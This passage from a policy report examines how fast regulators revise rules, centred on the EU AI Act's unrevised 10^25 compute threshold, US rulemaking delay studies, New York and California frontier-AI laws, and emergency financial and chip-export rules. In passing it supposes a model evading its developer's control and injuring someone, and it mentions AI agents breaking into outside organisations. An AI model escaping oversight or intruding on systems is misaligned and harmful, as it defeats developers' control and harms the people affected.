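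The European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025) gave two main reasons for the freeze. So many measures can make compliance costly and the rules hard to follow, and Parliament and Council need a lot of staff time to scrutinise them. The Commission presented the freeze as a quick, pragmatic way to simplify EU law. The letter, quoted in ESG Today's *EU to Delay CSRD Sustainability Reporting Standards for non-EU Companies*, acknowledged that the number of measures "is a concern for stakeholders". Roux (2025), in *Cleanup of EU financial services implementing texts begins*, linked the freeze to complaints from the financial sector. According to LexBlog, the Commission also thought the work would overburden its own departments.

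Several of the examples that Regulation Tomorrow gives from the frozen list are revisions of existing rules, which makes the list more relevant to keeping requirements current than if it contained only new rules. They include reviews of three standards on the records and reports that trading firms must produce, and of a 2022 regulation on commodity derivatives. The Commission also shelved two measures on how to calculate the thresholds at which a financial benchmark counts as "critical" or "significant". These thresholds closely resemble a compute threshold because they determine who must meet the stricter duties.

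For the mandates that had legal deadlines, the Commission said it would propose amending or repealing them when the parent law next came up for revision. A deadline in the framework law is therefore weaker protection than it appears. If the executive decides an update is not worth the trouble, the legislature can complain or take back the power, but it cannot easily force the update.

There is a good defence of the freeze, since the Commission consulted Parliament and Council first and 315 mandates remained. If the 115 really were unimportant, dropping them gave officials more time for the others. But every delegated rule needs drafting, consultation and scrutiny by a limited number of people, so a legislature that delegates hundreds of details can create a queue. In June 2026 ESMA also dropped a small number of items from its own planned work for the year, citing the extra work from a new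 package of financial reforms and the political push for simpler rules, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA letter to EC on de-prioritisation of deliverables* (2026).

For AI, this means that a power to update a threshold is of little use unless the regulator also has staff to do the work and a reason to prioritize it.

### Sixteen American rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 randomly selected major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule, with a range of about one year to nearly fourteen.

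The average time varied widely by agency, from just over a year at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to seven years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Department of Transportation averaged just over three years and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half. These averages are rough because each covers only four rules, and GAO warned that its sample was not representative.

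For most of the 16 rules, writing the proposal took at least as long as everything that followed it. The FDA spent about eight years preparing its proposed rule on drug labelling for physicians, and nearly five more finalizing it. Agency officials told GAO that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally begins, so these figures leave out some of the effort.

GAO could not attribute the differences to a single cause. Larger and more complex rules did not consistently take longer than minor ones. Officials pointed to changing priorities and the number of reviews a draft must pass. The White House's regulatory review office examined 12 of the 16 rules, and 10 of those 12 changed as a result. The office does not review the SEC's rules, which may help explain the SEC's speed.

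Officials also said that a legal deadline can speed up a rule. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on this, since it sets a 180-day deadline for the first minimum requirements, about half the time an established agency took for the quickest of GAO's 16 rules.

### Whether procedure has ossified rulemaking

American lawyers have debated since the early 1990s whether rulemaking has become "ossified". Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, used the word at a conference in 1990, and the law professor Thomas McGarity developed the idea in an article two years later. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) summarises McGarity's argument and then tests it.

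McGarity blamed all three branches of government, but mainly the courts. From the 1970s, judges began to take a "hard look" at new rules, expecting agencies to explain their decisions in detail, respond to important comments and consider alternatives. Presidents and Congress also required analyses, such as cost-benefit studies. Agencies that expected to be sued spent years building a defensible record, gave up on some rules, or tried to set policy through informal guidance instead.

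If this is right, rules should have taken longer to complete after the mid-1970s. Yackee and Yackee tested this by collecting every notice-and-comment rule they could find from between 1950 and 1990 at the Department of the Interior, which manages public land and wildlife. They found 2,718 final rules and measured the time from each published proposal to the final text.

Rulemaking slowed after 1975. Up to then, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of the proposal and 90% within a year. From 1976, it finished only about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90%. But Yackee and Yackee did not think this amounted to ossification. Only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more. The department issued over 50% more rules a year after the mid-1970s than in the two decades before, and it completed almost the same share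 of its proposals (88%, compared with 89% before).

The extra time may also have led to fuller explanations. Yackee and Yackee found that the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959, the Service changed a rule on two parks in Utah with little more than a statement that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986, it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park. The second kind of rule would be much more useful to a developer or member of the public who wants to know why a threshold has changed.

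Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), covered all active federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and reached a similar conclusion. It even suggested that procedural requirements might speed rules up, although the effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been waiting a long time. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) mentions a study of 150 EPA rules in which White House review was barely related to how long a rule took.

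Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that Yackee and Yackee had tested the wrong claim. Pierce argued that ossification affects rules that cause high-stakes disputes, roughly the hundred or so a year that the White House classes as economically significant, and that nobody thinks routine rules are ossified. Delays to the high-stakes rules may not show up in an average that includes thousands of minor ones.

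Pierce also objected to measuring the time from the proposal. Courts can reject a proposal that doesn't foreshadow the final rule or identify the evidence behind it, so agencies do much of the work before publishing one. In a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, Wendy Wagner and two colleagues found that the agency took about four years to publish a proposal and another year and a half to finish the rule. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules actually took six to eight years. This extrapolation is weak because the ratio comes from complicated pollution standards, and most of Interior's rules were very different.

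The time also varies widely with the type of rule. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which economically significant rules took about two and a half years from when they first appeared on the government's agenda. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months for the rules it examined. It also found that four workplace safety rules took an average of a decade from proposal to completion, because the agency expects strong industry resistance and proceeds very deliberately.

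The table puts the main US figures side by side, with the point at which each clock starts.

| Source | Rules | Clock starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposals from 1976 to 1990 | Published proposal | Within one year for about 65%, two years for about 90% |
| EPA study cited by Pierce | 90 rules on toxic air pollution | Work before the proposal | About 5.5 years on average |
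| Public Citizen, reported by Legal Planet | Economically significant rules | First listing on the agenda | About 2.5 years on average |
| GAO | 16 significant rules at four agencies | Agency's own starting date | Just over 4 years on average |

Both sides seem to be right about the rules they have in mind, since agencies can make routine rules in about a year and contested ones often take several. Courts and paperwork may not be the cause of the difference, because a contested rule would probably take longer under any procedure. Pierce's own example of efficient rulemaking is a board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's decisions, but it still needed up to five years to take the necessary measures.

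A change to a compute threshold could belong to either group. The text is short, and it requires a narrower range of evidence than a pollution standard. But lowering the threshold imposes new costs on companies that have the lawyers to contest it, so a regulator should plan for a contested rule, at least the first time.

### How often agencies come back to a rule

Most of these figures are about new rules. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West, McGarity and colleagues, 2017) has the best American evidence on revising existing rules. Its result is more interesting because McGarity had made the best-known case for ossification 25 years earlier.

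The study covers four programmes at the EPA, the Federal Communications Commission and the workplace safety agency, OSHA. According to Jotwell, it includes 183 original rules and all 462 revisions of them since the 1970s, or about two and a half revisions per rule. The agencies made many of these changes without any formal order to review their old rules, often because regulated groups asked for them.

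Agencies in these programmes do revise their rules, contrary to the common picture of regulators who write a rule and forget it. But two and a half revisions per rule is not many over a period that began in the 1970s. If the average rule in the sample was only ten years old, the agencies revised it about once every four years, which would be far too rarely for a compute threshold.

Requests to loosen a rule may reach the regulator sooner than requests to tighten it. A company that finds a rule outdated and expensive has a strong reason to ask for a change, but few people outside the industry would notice that a threshold had become too high to cover a dangerous model.

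### What these delays would do to a threshold

While an agency works on a revision, the old threshold stays in force and becomes more outdated. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold drifts by a factor of about 90 during the two and a half years that Public Citizen measured, and by about 1,300 during GAO's average of four years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the factors are about 16 and 81. The two-year freeze on EU financial measures would add another factor of 36 at the sixfold rate.

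The new threshold need not be that far off. Officials can keep updating their estimate until they publish the proposal, so the years of preparation don't add to the error. After that, the American procedure makes corrections risky, because a court may strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. An agency that learned of a large gain in efficiency halfway through might have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. The threshold's error therefore depends on the time from proposal to final rule. Most of the Interior Department's rules took a year or less, and a one-year delay makes the threshold wrong by a factor of six on its first day. The EPA's year and a half makes it wrong by a factor of about 15.

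The agency could reduce this error by proposing a formula or a range instead of a single number, so that the final rule could use the latest data. This would also give companies and the public a fair chance to comment on the method.

The two EU postponements, the fastest revisions in this record, suggest that a quick procedure needs limits set in advance. Parliament and Council had already decided what the Commission could change, for what reason and by how much, which left little to argue about. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act's compute threshold comes fairly close to this, although the Act doesn't limit the size of the change. Even if the Commission prepared such an amendment in a day, a 99-day wait between adoption and publication would still let the error grow by a factor of 1.6.

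## What AI laws have delegated and how far the powers have been used

The European Commission has had the power to change the AI Act's compute threshold since August 2024. More than two years later, the threshold is still 10²⁵ operations, although the Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary and experts and several governments have urged it to do so. The Commission consulted on and adopted other rules under the Act in the same period, so the threshold is a useful test of what a delegated power achieves in practice.

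### What the Commission may change

Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions for every delegated act under the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Article 97*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, covers powers in fourteen paragraphs of the Act.

| Paragraphs of the AI Act | What the Commission may change or specify |
|---|---|
| 6(6), 6(7) | The conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk duties |
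| 7(1), 7(3) | The individual uses on the high-risk list |
| 11(3), 47(5) | The technical documentation and the declaration of conformity for high-risk systems |
| 43(5), 43(6) | The procedures for checking conformity, including when an outside body must do the checking |
| 51(3) | The compute threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it |
| 52(4) | The criteria for designating a single model as a systemic risk |
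| 53(5), 53(6) | How developers of general-purpose models measure what they report, and what documentation they provide |
| 2(13), new in 2026 | Which high-risk duties may be limited for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| 30(2), new in 2026 | The list of types of AI system that national authorities use when they register conformity assessment bodies |

The twelve original powers last five years from 1 August 2024, and the two new ones five years from 27 July 2026. Each term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Commission must report on how it has used the powers at least nine months before a term ends, or by about November 2028 for the original twelve. As with EU financial standards, Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, or six if either asks for more time, and they can end the period early if both agree.

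Article 5, which contains the banned practices, is not among the fourteen, so Parliament and the Council had to add the ban on "nudification" themselves. The list also omits Article 55, so the Commission can decide which developers must assess and reduce systemic risk but cannot change that duty.

Of the two new powers, the one in Article 30(2) is mostly administrative. It lets the Commission add, withdraw or move official categories in the light of technical progress. The other, in Article 2(13), is a power to limit duties that overlap with other safety law, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU set a deadline of 2 August 2027 for using it. They set no deadline for updating the threshold under Article 51(3), leaving the timing to the Commission.

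### Three years at 10²⁵

Article 51(3) gives the Commission a duty as well as a power to amend the threshold. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The duty's weak point is that the Commission itself judges, in the first instance, whether an update is necessary.

Parliament and the Council reached final agreement on the Act in December 2023. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, then began an internal study of the chapter on general-purpose models. One of the study's clear conclusions was that the subject needed more research. From September 2024 to June 2025 the centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies, including one on compute thresholds.

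In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a model that it said had cost a fraction of what its rivals spent. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in an interview for Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach the frontier with less compute. He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. The number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, but the drop in compute needed to reach the frontier is a reason to lower it.

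*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to speed up a delegated act and raise the threshold to 10²⁶, ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. It called the existing threshold too blunt because it covered less capable models than the legislature had intended.

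That July, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plan for an update on 18 September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national representatives sit. His article, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), said that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut their classification. The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

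The Commission did not update the threshold in the next seven months. On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and Uuk's account of the meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no new threshold.

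There is no sign that the Commission had adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026. Even if it adopted one now, the objection period would normally delay the new threshold until March 2027 at the earliest, when the present one would be more than three years old.

### What the number is for

How high the threshold should be depends on whether it is meant to cover only the leading models or every model above a fixed level of capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the study for the Joint Research Centre, considered both aims.

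Erben and colleagues recommended using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise it to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ captures too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also wanted the regulator to review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it captures, what recent models can do and how fast algorithms are improving. These recommendations don't represent the Commission's position.

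The AI Act gives this reading some support by defining "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model that led the field in 2023 stops qualifying once better ones appear. But a model that could help make a biological weapon in 2023 can still do so in 2026. Erben and colleagues replied that society may adapt in the meantime, for instance by using newer models for defence. That may be true of some cyberattacks, but it seems much less likely for weapons that have no quick defence.

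An updated compute threshold depends heavily on what it is meant to track. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth had continued for three more years, a threshold that followed the leading models from 10²⁵ in December 2023 would now be between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷. A threshold that followed a fixed level of capability would have fallen below 4 × 10²³, even if algorithmic efficiency improved only threefold a year. The two thresholds differ by a factor of at least 1,700, and an official could defend either as keeping the law current.

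Hardware shows why so many developers can now cross a fixed line. Erben and colleagues estimate training compute as

C = N × H × L × U,

where *N* is the number of chips, *H* is each chip's peak speed, *L* is how long training lasts and *U* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If such a cluster runs at 40% of peak speed, it passes 10²⁵ operations after about 18 days and needs nearly six months to reach 10²⁶. Most leading training runs last two to four months, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted most runs on a cluster of that size. But xAI had a cluster of 100,000 of these chips in July 2024, and at the same efficiency it would pass 10²⁶ in 29 days.

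What counts towards *C* is also disputed. The AI Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material that another model writes). Erben and colleagues would leave out most of this compute, because developers can reuse the data and outsiders can hardly trace it. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, they would count only the largest part, 10²⁵, rather than the total, 10²⁶, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

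These rules matter most for models near the threshold. If a delegated act changed the threshold without settling how to count, identical models from two developers could fall on different sides of it.

### The rules that did advance

In early February 2026, the Commission drew up an internal list of the secondary rules under the AI Act that it would work on that year. Rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models came first, and a review of the compute threshold was also a priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, energy reporting and codes of practice, though it was unclear whether this ruled them out for the year. LexisNexis explains that the Commission can set its own priorities in this way wherever the basic law sets no date.

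Reviewing the threshold while setting aside the criteria for systemic risk is odd, because the higher the threshold, the more the AI Office has to rely on those criteria to designate dangerous models one by one. The criteria include a model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, and its number of registered users. The Commission can designate a model under the existing criteria, but those criteria are likely to go out of date too.

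The table compares the threshold with the enforcement rules at the top of the list.

| Period | Compute threshold | Enforcement rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Briefing for member states planned for the 18th | |
| December 2025 | | Drafting under way, with a discussion among national officials planned for the 15th |
| February 2026 | Review on the priority list | First on the priority list |
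| March and April 2026 | No commitment to an update by 9 April | Draft open for comment from 12 March to 9 April |
| July 2026 | Still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of the 27th | Adopted on the 20th, published on the 21st |
| August 2026 | | In force on the 10th |

The enforcement rules are significant, and the European Commission set them through an implementing act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for the source code and the weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show how officials tested the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

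Officials drew on precedents when they designed the procedures, according to *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (PPC Land, 2026) dates the draft to 12 March 2026 and reports that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of June. The Commission adopted it 20 days after that target, 130 days after the date of the draft. It entered into force 151 days after the date of the draft, which is 99 days less than the Digital Omnibus took from proposal to entry into force.

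The final text also raises the minimum time developers have to answer the Commission's preliminary findings to 21 days. The draft set it at 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

These procedural rules were due by 2 August 2026. On that date, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to order models off the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The rules came eight days late, according to the date in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The delay did little harm because the AI Office did not send its first formal requests for information until later that month.

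The Commission has since drafted a similar act for AI systems rather than models. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), published on 19 November, broadly supports the draft's safeguards for access to files and its rules on limitation periods, after which it is too late to impose or enforce a penalty. The institute also asks for equal treatment on time limits and stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

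### Why the threshold stayed where it was

Procedure explains the least of the delay. If the Commission had published a draft threshold on the day of the planned briefing in September 2025 and then moved at the pace of the enforcement rules, it would have adopted the new number in late January 2026. The three-month objection period would have ended in late April, or in late July if Parliament or the Council had asked for an extension. This period makes a delegated act slower than an implementing act, but it begins only after the Commission has adopted the act.

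Scientific uncertainty is a better explanation. Nobody knew how many models the existing threshold would capture. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates up to August 2026 range from 25 models to about 2,000. They also warn that compute is becoming a weaker guide to capability. In one example, developers further trained a model using direct preference optimisation, which teaches it from pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than the original training. The average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but techniques like this can improve particular dangerous skills by much more. Erben and colleagues wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

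An official could reasonably hesitate on this evidence, but three things make doubt a weaker excuse for waiting more than two years. The Act requires the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which is a lower standard than scientific consensus. The Commission also has better information than the outside experts, who had to infer much about training from limited public data and informal conversations with companies' staff. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Officials also don't have to get the threshold exactly right if they expect to revise it in six months.

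Part of the doubt was also about the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues wrote that the main questions, including which models the threshold should capture, are hard to answer from a purely scientific perspective. More research can show how many models each possible threshold would cover, but it cannot settle whether the Commission should follow the frontier or a fixed level of danger.

The remaining explanation is political choice, for which the evidence is mostly indirect. Raising the threshold would have pleased France, Germany and much of the industry, but by the autumn of 2026 it would have looked like deregulation just after AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Lowering it would have brought smaller developers under the rules while the Commission was promising to cut red tape. Any change would also have required the Commission to defend a number of its own instead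 of the legislature's, while leaving the threshold alone required no decision that anybody could object to.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from late September that the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation. They worried that doing so would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast change. However, the enforcement rules show that the Commission can finish a rule in a few months when it has to.

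The delay in revising the threshold was probably mainly a political choice, and it was easy to justify because the threshold's purpose was unsettled. Limited staff may have contributed, since the people who would revise the threshold also had to prepare for enforcement. But staff shortages don't fully explain why a review that was officially a priority in February had apparently produced no draft by December.

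A shorter objection period would therefore have made no difference so far. A deadline in Article 51(3) might have made a difference, although the Commission has sometimes ignored deadlines in EU financial law. A clearer statement of the threshold's purpose would have helped more. If the Act had said that the threshold should cover "the twenty models with the most training compute", or "every model as capable as the best of 2023", officials could have worked out a new number from the evidence, and critics could have checked it.

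### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of frontier models and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The largest developers will pay the office's running costs.

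The office can make rules to implement the law "as needed". The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that these rules could include further reporting or publication requirements, such as a requirement to provide information after a safety incident. The office can also accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own if they are at least roughly equivalent. New York's incident-reporting requirements could then follow federal ones without an amendment to the law each time.

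The statute itself sets the main thresholds, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The power to implement a law doesn't normally include the power to change its definitions, so the office probably cannot change either threshold. Instead, from January 2028, it must report every year to the governor and the legislature, including any updates it recommends.

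California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds. The law gives its oversight agency no broad rulemaking power, as DWT points out, so changing the thresholds is up to the legislature.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | What the executive can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission, subject to objection | Raise or lower the number when necessary |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Legislature | Write implementing rules, add reporting duties and recommend updates |
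| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Legislature | Enforce the law, without broad rulemaking power |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10²⁶ | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Review the number every two years and write minimum requirements |

New York enacted its thresholds through legislation faster than the EU adopted its enforcement rules, although the EU's design is, as written, the most flexible of the four. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original act on 19 December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced an amendment on 6 January 2026 that, among other changes, added the thresholds for compute and revenue. Hochul signed it 80 days later, on 27 March. The EU's enforcement rules took 130 days from draft to adoption.

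The comparison is too favorable to New York. Hochul and the legislature had agreed on the changes before the amendment was introduced, and they copied California's numbers instead of working out their own. The act had also passed the legislature in June 2025, nine months before its final version. Still, the episode shows that a legislature can revise a compute threshold within months when the governor and lawmakers already agree. A technical update that no politician is asking for would be harder, and New York has no experience with that yet.

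### Testing 10²⁶

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The disclosure was the first serious test of these thresholds.

The effect on New York's law depends on the duty. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic has at least one such model, which the word "most" suggests, it must still publish a safety framework. Other duties apply model by model. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model within 72 hours. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would not be a frontier model under the law, even if it led the field, so Anthropic could release it without a transparency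 report. If the model evaded Anthropic's control and injured somebody, the 72-hour rule would apparently not apply.

A company with no model above 10²⁶ would owe nothing at all under the act, however capable its models were.

New York's office might close part of this gap with a rule requiring companies that already count as large frontier developers to report on their other advanced models as well. A company's lawyers would surely question whether such a rule implements the act or extends it. The office's first recommendations for changing the definition are not due until 2028. By then, if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could reach the same capability with about a seventh of the compute it needs now.

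The disclosure also undermines an assumption behind the advice to the EU. Erben and colleagues expected training compute to keep growing faster than algorithms improved. They said that efficiency gains overtaking the growth in compute would be a failure requiring a lower threshold, and perhaps a cut-off date to exclude old models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. One company's models can't establish this for the whole industry, but forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold depend on compute estimates like these.

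It also makes enforcement harder. Erben and colleagues suggested that a regulator could catch false declarations by looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. If an honest developer can build a leading model with less compute than outsiders thought possible, this check will flag that developer too.

If the European Commission had raised the threshold to 10²⁶ operations in 2025, as the industry submission and its own outside experts recommended, some of the most capable models of 2026 would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk. The AI Office would have had to designate them one at a time, under criteria that the Commission had put off revising. The old threshold covers any of those models that used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Anthropic now prefers that number for American law. So, apparently by luck, the EU covers these models better than it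 would have if the Commission had updated the threshold promptly.

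## Emergency rules, temporary powers and automatic adjustment

Consultations and objection periods can delay a rule change for months after a regulator has decided to make it. Some regulators have ways to skip these steps. A law can also let a formula, a test or an expiry date change a rule without waiting for anyone's decision.

### The same threshold by two routes

EU law requires investors to report a large net short position (the amount by which their bets on a share's price falling exceed the shares they hold) to a national regulator. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the reporting threshold was 0.2% of a company's share capital. On 16 March 2020, after European stock markets had fallen 30% in under four weeks, ESMA (2020) halved it to 0.1% by emergency decision. The decision took effect as soon as ESMA published it on its website.

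The table shows what happened next, with dates from ESMA's *How to report the NSPs under the new reporting threshold of 0.1%* (2022).

| Period | Threshold | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Until 16 March 2020 | 0.2% | The 2012 law on short selling |
| 16 March 2020 to March 2021 | 0.1% | ESMA's emergency decision, renewed three times |
| March 2021 to 28 January 2022 | 0.2% | The 2012 law again |
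| From 31 January 2022 | 0.1% | A delegated act of the Commission |

The permanent change took 263 days from ESMA's formal opinion of 13 May 2021. Little was left to work out by then, since firms had already reported at 0.1% for a year and ESMA thought the extra cost to them would be negligible. The Commission still took four and a half months to adopt an act that replaced one paragraph, and publication took another 106 days.

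In the meantime, the looser threshold applied again for about ten months. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/27* (2022), markets had partly recovered, so the lower threshold "could no longer be extended as an emergency measure".

A gap like that would probably be more dangerous in AI. A temporary measure can outlast a stock market crash, but an AI capability doesn't usually go away once developers know how to produce it. An emergency rule that lapsed after a year would end while the danger was still growing, so the permanent rule has to be ready before then.

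The short-selling change was also easy to make because, as ESMA pointed out, it only altered the threshold for an existing reporting duty and didn't stop anyone from trading. A developer that crosses a compute threshold has to evaluate its model and reduce the risks, which costs far more than filing a form, so suddenly lowering that threshold would meet more resistance.

### Limits on temporary powers

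Under Article 28 of the short-selling law, ESMA can use this power only if a threat to the orderly functioning or stability of markets has cross-border effects and national authorities have failed to deal with it adequately. In March 2020, for example, Spain and Italy had banned short sales of certain shares for only one day. ESMA must also consider whether the measure would do disproportionate harm to the market, consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, and normally give national authorities 24 hours' notice. It must publish its reasons and evidence. The measure expires after three months unless ESMA renews it under the same conditions. The EU's highest court has upheld the power.

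ESMA has a similar power to ban financial products, which it used in 2018 against binary options. These are bets that pay a fixed sum if, say, a share price is above a certain level at a certain time, and otherwise pay nothing. A later decision on EUR-Lex records that ESMA banned their sale to retail clients from 2 July 2018, initially for three months. This was less of an emergency. According to Mondaq, ESMA had announced in December 2017 that national measures weren't working, and it took evidence until 5 February 2018. The ban therefore began more than six months after the announcement.

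The handover to permanent rules went better than it did for short selling. ESMA kept renewing the temporary ban for a year, which gave national regulators time to adopt permanent measures. Regulation Tomorrow (2019) reports that ESMA let the ban end in July 2019 because most of them had adopted measures at least as strict.

The original *Regulation (EU) No 600/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) required ESMA to renew a ban every three months, which is a short term for this kind of work. The current version (EUR-Lex, consolidated text, 2025) requires a review at least every six months and lets ESMA renew a ban for a year at a time after two renewals. ESMA asked the Commission to extend temporary measures to 18 months and to find a way to make them permanent (Financial Institutions News, *ESMA reports on product intervention*, 2020).

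The same law allows ESMA to ban a product before anyone has sold it. An AI regulator with an equivalent power could stop a model's release while it developed a general rule, if it knew about the model in time.

EU law also has an urgency procedure for delegated acts, which lets an act apply at once instead of after the objection period. The Commission must repeal the act if Parliament or the Council objects. A 2016 agreement between the three institutions reserves the procedure for exceptional cases, such as threats to health and safety, and the Commission can use it only where the parent law provides for it, which Article 97 of the AI Act does not. If Parliament and the Council added such a clause for the compute threshold, a new threshold would apply at least three months sooner and they would keep their right to object, but a developer could spend weeks preparing for a threshold that was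 then repealed.

### Chip rules that apply before the comments arrive

American agencies can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often uses this method for export controls, which the law exempts from most of the usual rulemaking procedure.

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued an interim final rule restricting exports to China of advanced chips for training AI. The chip limits took effect two weeks later, months before the public comment period closed. They covered chips that both calculated very fast and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and was otherwise about as fast. BIS dropped the data-exchange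 condition in another interim final rule in October 2023, 375 days after the first.

BIS put its original limits into force much faster than an ordinary rule, but then took a year to fix an obvious gap. It could have issued the correction as quickly as the original, so procedure did not require the delay. Asking for comments beforehand might have exposed the gap earlier, but it would also have given Chinese buyers months to stock up.

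The next major change, the "diffusion rule", did not last. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration. It would have extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world and controlled the export of some AI models' weights. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May. The law firm Gibson Dunn expected much of the rule to survive the change of president and told companies to "plan now for its implementation" (Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*). Two days before the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It promised a replacement, but according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody outside the government knew what form this would take or when it would arrive.

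Companies that followed the advice had prepared for a rule that never fully applied. The procedure was only part of the reason, because a new administration could also have opposed a rule made in the ordinary way. An agency that can make rules in two weeks can usually repeal them just as quickly, but the administration would have had more trouble repealing an ordinary rule, because that normally requires a new round of notice and comment.

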